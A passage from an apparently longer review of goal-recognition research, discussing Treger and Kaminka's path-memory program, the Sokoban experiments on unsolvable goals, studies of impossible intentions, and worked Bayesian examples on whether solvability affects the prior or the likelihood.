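People generally inferred the goal fastest when the path stayed furthest from the other object. This path was the straight line when one object was the goal, but the least efficient of the seven when the second object was. People were slowest when the path began like one that led to the other object, even though they had not seen the paths beforehand.

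Treger and Kaminka simulated the experiment and gave several recognition programs increasingly long portions of each path. They recorded the point from which each program kept the correct goal above 50%, then compared it with people's average response time. Ramírez and Geffner's method and two later methods based on efficiency gave identical results, which accounted for 39% of the variation in people's times. For one of the objects, these programs identified the goal early on every path, while people's times varied. A method that measures how clearly a robot's movement reveals its goal accounted for only 5%.

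Treger and Kaminka's own program stores known paths to each goal. If the movement so far matches a stored path, that path scores 1. Otherwise, the program constructs a route that joins the stored path at its nearest point and then follows the best route to the goal. The path's score is the cost of the best route from the start divided by the cost of this constructed route, including the movement already made. The program gives each goal the score of its highest-scoring path, then rescales the goals' scores into probabilities.

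Suppose the shortest route to either object has a length of 10 and the arm has already moved a distance of 4. To reach the first object, the arm would have to move 1 more to join a known path and then 7 to finish, so the total is 12 and the score is 10/12, or 0.83. If the total for the second object is 15, its score is 10/15, or 0.67. The first object then has a probability of 56%.

This program accounted for 69% of the variation in people's response times. When the researchers removed each path from the program's memory before testing it on that path, the figure rose to 80%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only 14 paths in one task. The program also had the paths in memory from the start, whereas participants could only have learned them during the experiment. Comparing participants' early and late trials would be a more direct test.

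Another, simpler reason people might hesitate is that a path that first curves towards the wrong object is misleading even to someone who has never seen another path. The evidence from a second task is weaker. According to an abstract in Kaminka's *Publications*, the program was only slightly better than existing methods at predicting how people recognise hand-drawn shapes.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a related program, ROTE, which represents behaviour as scripts. It predicted people's next actions about as accurately as human observers did. This suggests that familiar routines are a useful guide to behaviour, although an observer can predict someone's next action without knowing their goal.

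The robot arm could reach both objects, so the experiment did not test impossible goals. Treger and Kaminka's formula has the usual difficulty with infinite costs, but a stored path that matches the movement scores 1 without the program calculating costs. If the memory included failed attempts, the program could recognise an impossible goal from the way people usually start towards it.

The Sokoban participants had such memories from the unsolvable puzzles, so they may have recognised the actor's step as the start of an attempt they had made themselves. Asking people who had never played on those maps to make the same judgements would show how much the ratings depend on this experience.

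### Turning to solvability when the move is uninformative

Zhang and colleagues suggest "information seeking" as another alternative to ordinary Bayesian inference. On this account, people look first at what the actor does, and consider timing and solvability only if the actions do not reveal the goal. This would save effort, because an observer can see at a glance which way the worker moved but may have to work through the whole puzzle to find out whether it can be solved.

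The existing ratings make it hard to distinguish this strategy from Bayesian inference, because strong evidence also reduces the effect of a small prior preference on a Bayesian observer's final judgement. Suppose people start by giving the solvable goal a probability of 0.56, and a step towards either goal favours that goal by 3.7 to 1. A Bayesian observer would then give the solvable goal 0.82 after a step towards it, and the impossible goal 0.74 after a step towards it. An observer who considered only the step would give 0.79 in both cases. People's average ratings were 0.81 and 0.76. This difference of five points is between the eight expected from a Bayesian observer and the zero expected from one who considered only the step.

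The moves were uninformative on both the easy-goal and the competing-path maps. If people turn to solvability in such cases, it should affect their ratings on both, but the regressions found a clear effect only on the competing-path maps. On the easy-goal maps, people may have stopped reasoning once they noticed that one goal was much easier.

Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested a program with a similar rule. It ranked goals by the actor's moves and used the pause only to break ties. With an accurate model of thinking time, it scored 4.43 on the scale where lower is better and random guessing scores 10. A program that always added the two kinds of evidence did better, at 3.82. With a cruder model of thinking time, the tie-breaking program did better, scoring 6.16 compared with 7.10 for the program that added the evidence. A program that ignored the pause scored 6.22.

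Using a clue only to break ties therefore wastes good evidence, but it limits errors when the observer does not know how to interpret the clue. People who are unsure what a pause means, or whether a puzzle has a solution, may have good reason to rely on the actor's moves first.

The 2024 experiment could not show the order in which people considered the evidence, because they saw the map and the behaviour together and gave a single rating. Zhang proposes tracking people's eyes and directing their attention to different information. Response times could also help, because people who work out solvability only when they need it should take longer to judge an uninformative move.

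Observers outside the laboratory can also look for more evidence. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) models an observer who chooses where to look. In its example, the observer can place one monitor on a map to find out which of two goals an actor is heading for. A monitor on a stretch shared by both routes will almost certainly detect the actor but will not help identify the goal. A monitor on the route to only one goal is useful whether or not it detects the actor. If 90% of actors heading for the green goal and 5% of those heading for the purple goal would pass the monitor, detecting the actor raises the probability of green from 50% to 95%, and not detecting the actor lowers it to about 10%.

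In simulations on a grid, this approach identified goals considerably better than passive recognition. Researchers have not yet established whether people choose their evidence the same way. Monash University's *human active goal recognition* outlines a project to compare the model with human observers in interactive tasks. To test the account of solvability, such an experiment would need to let observers check whether a goal can be reached, with some penalty for checking, and record whether they check before or after watching the actor move.

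## Whether solvability belongs in the prior or the likelihood

In the Sokoban ratings, an impossible goal started with a slightly lower rating than a possible one, and a move towards either goal raised its rating by about the same amount. This fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that solvability belongs in the prior because it is "an inherent property of the goal", whereas actions and thinking times are part of what the observer sees.

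However, the likelihood can also depend on any property of the goal that affects how people pursue it. Like solvability, distance is a property of the goal that follows from the map, the starting position and the available actions. Planning models use distance to calculate the likelihood, because people take different routes to near and distant goals. The easiness prior also uses distance, without contradiction, so solvability could likewise belong in both the prior and the likelihood.

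### How an impossible goal changes behaviour

An actor with an impossible goal eventually behaves differently from one with a possible goal. When its goal is impossible, the planner that Zhang and colleagues built sets off, keeps returning to positions it has already considered, and gives up. An observer who sees an actor do this has evidence that the goal is impossible.

Suppose a map has one solvable goal and one impossible goal, and the prior probability that the actor has the impossible goal is 0.44. If 90% of people with the impossible goal eventually press the button to declare the puzzle unsolvable, and 5% of people with the solvable goal press it by mistake, seeing the actor press it raises that probability to 0.93. Being impossible made the goal less likely before the actor moved but more likely after the button press. A prior alone cannot produce both effects, because it shifts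 the goal's probability in the same direction whatever the actor does.

The 2024 experiment was poorly suited to detecting such an effect, because observers saw only three moves and the researchers did not analyse the trials in which the actor pressed the button.

### What the actor believes

Solvability affects which goal an actor chooses, and how they first pursue it, only through what the actor believes is possible. Adding the actor's belief to Bayes' rule gives:

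P(goal, belief | behaviour) ∝ P(belief) × P(goal | belief) × P(behaviour | goal, belief)

The model in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers goals and beliefs together, as the food-truck model does. The observer's own knowledge affects P(belief). For example, a guard who knows that a door is locked may think the person approaching it is more likely to know too.

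Suppose 30% of actors know that goal B is impossible, and the rest think they can reach either A or B. The actors who know B is impossible choose it 5% of the time, and the rest choose it half the time. The prior for B is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.37. Only 4% of the actors who choose B know it is impossible, so nearly all of them will set off as they would towards any other goal. Solvability therefore lowers the prior noticeably but hardly changes the likelihood of the first few moves.

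The result is different if someone else assigns the goals, as the researchers did when participants solved the puzzles. If they assign A and B equally often, the prior probability of B is 0.5 whatever the actors know, and 30% of the actors with goal B know it is impossible. If those actors give up immediately, an observer who sees the actor set off should lower the probability of B to 0.41. The actors know as much as before, but their knowledge now affects the likelihood instead of the prior.

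People in the 2024 study nevertheless discounted impossible goals before the actor moved, perhaps because they were applying an expectation from everyday life.

The actor's belief also explains why the cases so far call for different treatment.

| Impossible goal | What the actor believes at the start | Reason to discount it beforehand | Behaviour that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The absent food truck | It may be there | Only the actor's own doubts | Going to look |
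| The gem behind two doors | It is within reach, which is true | None | Using the key on the first door |
| The unsolvable Sokoban puzzle | It probably has a solution | Weak | Setting off towards it, and later giving up |
| The conference room, if the actor knows it is locked | There is no way in at present | Strong | Waiting at the door |

### Whether observers take the belief into account

In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) argue that a person who wants to do something must consider whether they can do it before they can form an intention. Their example is a driver whose car has a faulty alternator. If she does not know about the fault, an observer will say that she intends to start the car, even if the observer is certain that she will fail. If she knows the car won't start, the observer will say only that she wishes to start it.

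Malle and Knobe did not test this example, but in a related experiment they asked 206 students to choose a verb to complete a teacher's sentence about returning papers the next day. When the sentence began with "Seriously", 80% chose a verb of intention, such as "plan" or "intend". When the teacher was not sure it was going to work, 47% still did, and "hope" became the most popular choice. Doubt about success made people less willing to attribute an intention.

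Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, in *Impossible Intentions*, tested whether people think someone can intend to do what they believe is impossible. They gave 540 people short stories in which a character, such as a captured soldier who expects to be tortured or a man whose car has broken down, believes a task is either possible or impossible and says they will do it. On a seven-point scale, participants' agreement that the character intended to do the task averaged 6.32 when the character thought it was possible and 5.25 when they thought it was impossible. This suggests that Malle and Knobe were wrong to treat a belief in impossibility as ruling out an intention.

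Participants may have just been taking the characters at their word, though. In a second experiment, a physicist called Sabrina says she will solve a proof. When participants had to choose between "actually does intend" and "is only telling herself she intends", 92% attributed a real intention if she thought the proof was possible, but only 46% did if she thought it was impossible. In a third experiment, Sabrina also cancels all her other work to focus on the proof, and the figures rose to 96% and 82%.

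Most people therefore concluded from Sabrina's commitment that she intended to do something she believed was impossible. Buckwalter and colleagues varied what the character believed, but not whether the task was actually impossible. In the Sokoban study, what was possible varied, but what observers knew about the actor's beliefs did not. An experiment that varied both the actor's beliefs and what was possible could show which one observers respond to.

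### When a long shot is worth trying

An actor may also pursue a goal they think they will probably fail to reach. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from early childhood, assume that others weigh the reward of a goal against the cost of pursuing it. The difference between the two is the plan's utility, and the probability that an actor chooses a plan is:

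P(plan) ∝ exp(utility / κ)

A larger κ means the actor chooses less reliably. For simplicity, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues write the formula for an actor with perfect information, but they stress that real people act on the rewards and costs they expect. If success is uncertain, the expected utility is the chance of success multiplied by the reward, minus the cost.

Suppose someone can go to a café or to a famous bakery across town. The café is certainly open and is worth 10 points, and the trip subtracts 2, for a utility of 8. The bakery may be closed, but it is worth 100 points, and the trip subtracts 10. With κ set to 2, their choice depends on how likely they think it is that the bakery is open.

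| Chance that the bakery is open | Expected utility of going there | Probability of choosing it over the café |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 73% |
| 10% | 0 | 2% |
| 0% | −10 | 0.01% |

An observer who reasons like this assigns a goal a lower prior as the actor's expected chance of achieving it falls, though a large enough reward can make up for a small chance. The observer therefore does not need a special rule for impossible goals.

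As with the food truck, the observer usually can't tell a high expectation of success from a strong desire. Someone who keeps trying the conference room door must either think they have a reasonable chance of getting in or want to get in very much.

No reward for reaching a goal makes trying worthwhile if the actor is certain to fail, but people can have other reasons to try. In the car story, an angry neighbour is threatening a driver whose car is blocking the way. Trying the ignition might calm the neighbour down even if the car does not start. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow for actions that are rewarding in themselves, though they think observers turn to this explanation only when the usual one fails. An observer could then say that the driver's real goal was to be seen trying, which he could achieve.

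Young children connect what people pursue with what they can do. In one experiment, five-year-olds met a puppet who preferred crackers to cookies and another who liked both equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When the researchers asked which puppet could not climb, the children chose the one who preferred crackers. They inferred that this puppet could not reach the crackers because it wanted them but took the cookies instead.

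Children also understand that people can be wrong about what they will get. In another experiment, two puppets chose the same unusual fruit, and one said "yuck" after tasting it. Four-year-olds correctly identified that puppet as the one who had never seen the fruit.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that this everyday theory may not allow enough for bad planning. If so, observers may underestimate the probability of an impossible goal that the actor has not thought through. People's judgements about the gem behind two doors suggest that adults do allow for bad planning when the rest of the route makes the mistake clear.

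### Goals that do not come to mind

The Sokoban and gem experiments gave observers a short list of goals. In ordinary life, observers have to think of the possible goals themselves, and they cannot consider one that does not occur to them, however high its prior. Solvability could therefore affect a judgement before the prior or the likelihood does, by influencing which goals observers think of.

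Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied how people come up with goals in their 2024 experiment with lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words, too many for a person to check one by one. In their model, the observer thinks of a few words that would complete what the actor has built so far, and gives each a weight:

weight = P(goal, plans, behaviour) / Q(goal)

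The numerator measures how plausible the word is and how well it explains the actor's moves. Q is the probability that the observer thinks of the word. Dividing by Q prevents a word from seeming more likely just because it is easy to think of, but it cannot correct for words the observer never thinks of.

The model matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, its overlap with people's guesses was 0.35, compared with 0.31 for a model that considered every possible word. The overlap between two groups of people was 0.44. People could also get stuck on their early guesses. When the word was "mother", the first few moves suggested "atom" and "custom", and many participants kept those guesses after the actor began building something else.

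The experiment does not show whether people think of impossible goals, because the website only let participants enter words that could be spelled with the available blocks.

In other settings, knowing that a goal is impossible might stop people from thinking of it. A guard who knows that the conference room is locked may not consider it when someone enters the corridor. If the person stops at the door, the guard thinks of the room and raises its probability from zero to something substantial. This change would look like a likelihood effect because it depends on the person's behaviour, but the guard need not have changed their view of how people act when they want to enter a locked room. Labelling the two goals A and B, as in the Sokoban experiment, prevents this confusion.

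### Telling a prior from a likelihood

Log odds provide a way to test whether solvability affects the prior or the likelihood:

log [P(A | behaviour) / P(B | behaviour)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + log [P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)]

If solvability affects only the prior, making B impossible changes only the first term on the right. An experimenter could test this by showing the same behaviours on two versions of a map, one where B is solvable and one where it is impossible, and checking whether the difference between the versions is the same for every behaviour.

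The published averages from the action maps allow a rough version of this test, which Zhang and colleagues did not carry out. The average rating for the solvable goal began at 0.56 and rose to 0.81 when the actor moved towards it, an increase in log odds from 0.24 to 1.45, or 1.21. If a move towards the impossible goal is equally informative, it should subtract 1.21 and lower the solvable goal's rating to about 0.275. The observed average was 0.24, which is close to what we would expect if solvability affected only the prior. The move towards the impossible goal changed the log odds slightly more, by 1.39, so there is no sign that people gave that move less weight because the goal was impossible.

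This calculation uses group averages, which can hide differences between people. Converting each person's rating to log odds instead would not work, because the researchers coded "very confident" as a probability of 0 or 1, which has infinite log odds. The two moves may also have differed in how informative they were for reasons unrelated to solvability. Ratings of the same moves on maps where both goals were solvable would help rule this out.

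The regressions showed no clear effect of solvability on the action maps once people had seen a move. This does not refute a small effect of solvability on the prior, because a constant change in log odds changes a probability less as the other evidence gets stronger.

| Odds from the behaviour | Probability if the goals start equal | Probability if the goal starts at 0.56 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
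| No behaviour seen | 0.50 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 3.35 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 4 points |
| 20 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 point |
| 100 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.2 points |

The second row matches the action maps. An average difference of 4 points would result if one person in five moved their answer by one step, since neighbouring answers on the rating scale were 20 points apart. To lower the BIC, the three solvability terms had to improve the fit by 22 points, which is a demanding test for such a small effect. A larger study might still detect it.

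The regressions were not designed to find a likelihood effect, because they had no term for whether a move or pause counted differently when a goal was impossible.

On the competing-path maps, the moves revealed little about the goal, so if solvability affects only the prior, its effect should be about the same before and after the moves. Before the actor moved, the solvable goal's average rating was 0.57, so switching which goal was solvable would change a rating by about 14 points. The midpoints of the regression intervals imply a change of about 15 points after the moves. The two estimates agree well, but the intervals are wide, and most of the later effect came from the solvability of the goal with two routes.

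We can make a similar comparison with the Sabrina experiments by treating the share of people who attributed a real intention as a probability. Believing that the proof was impossible lowered the log odds by 2.6 when participants knew only what she said, and by 1.8 when they also knew that she had cancelled her other work. If solvability affected only the prior, the two reductions should be equal. The difference between them could easily be due to chance, because only three of the 80 people in one group denied that she had a real intention. The results are therefore compatible with an effect on the prior alone, but also with a sizeable effect on the likelihood.

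The poor fit of the offline models does not by itself show whether people rule out impossible goals, because those models also ignore evidence from the actor's moves on the easy-goal and competing-path maps, even when both goals have solutions. They would fit worse on those maps even if they handled impossible goals exactly as people do. A better test would compare two versions of the lookahead model that differ only in whether an impossible goal has a likelihood of zero.
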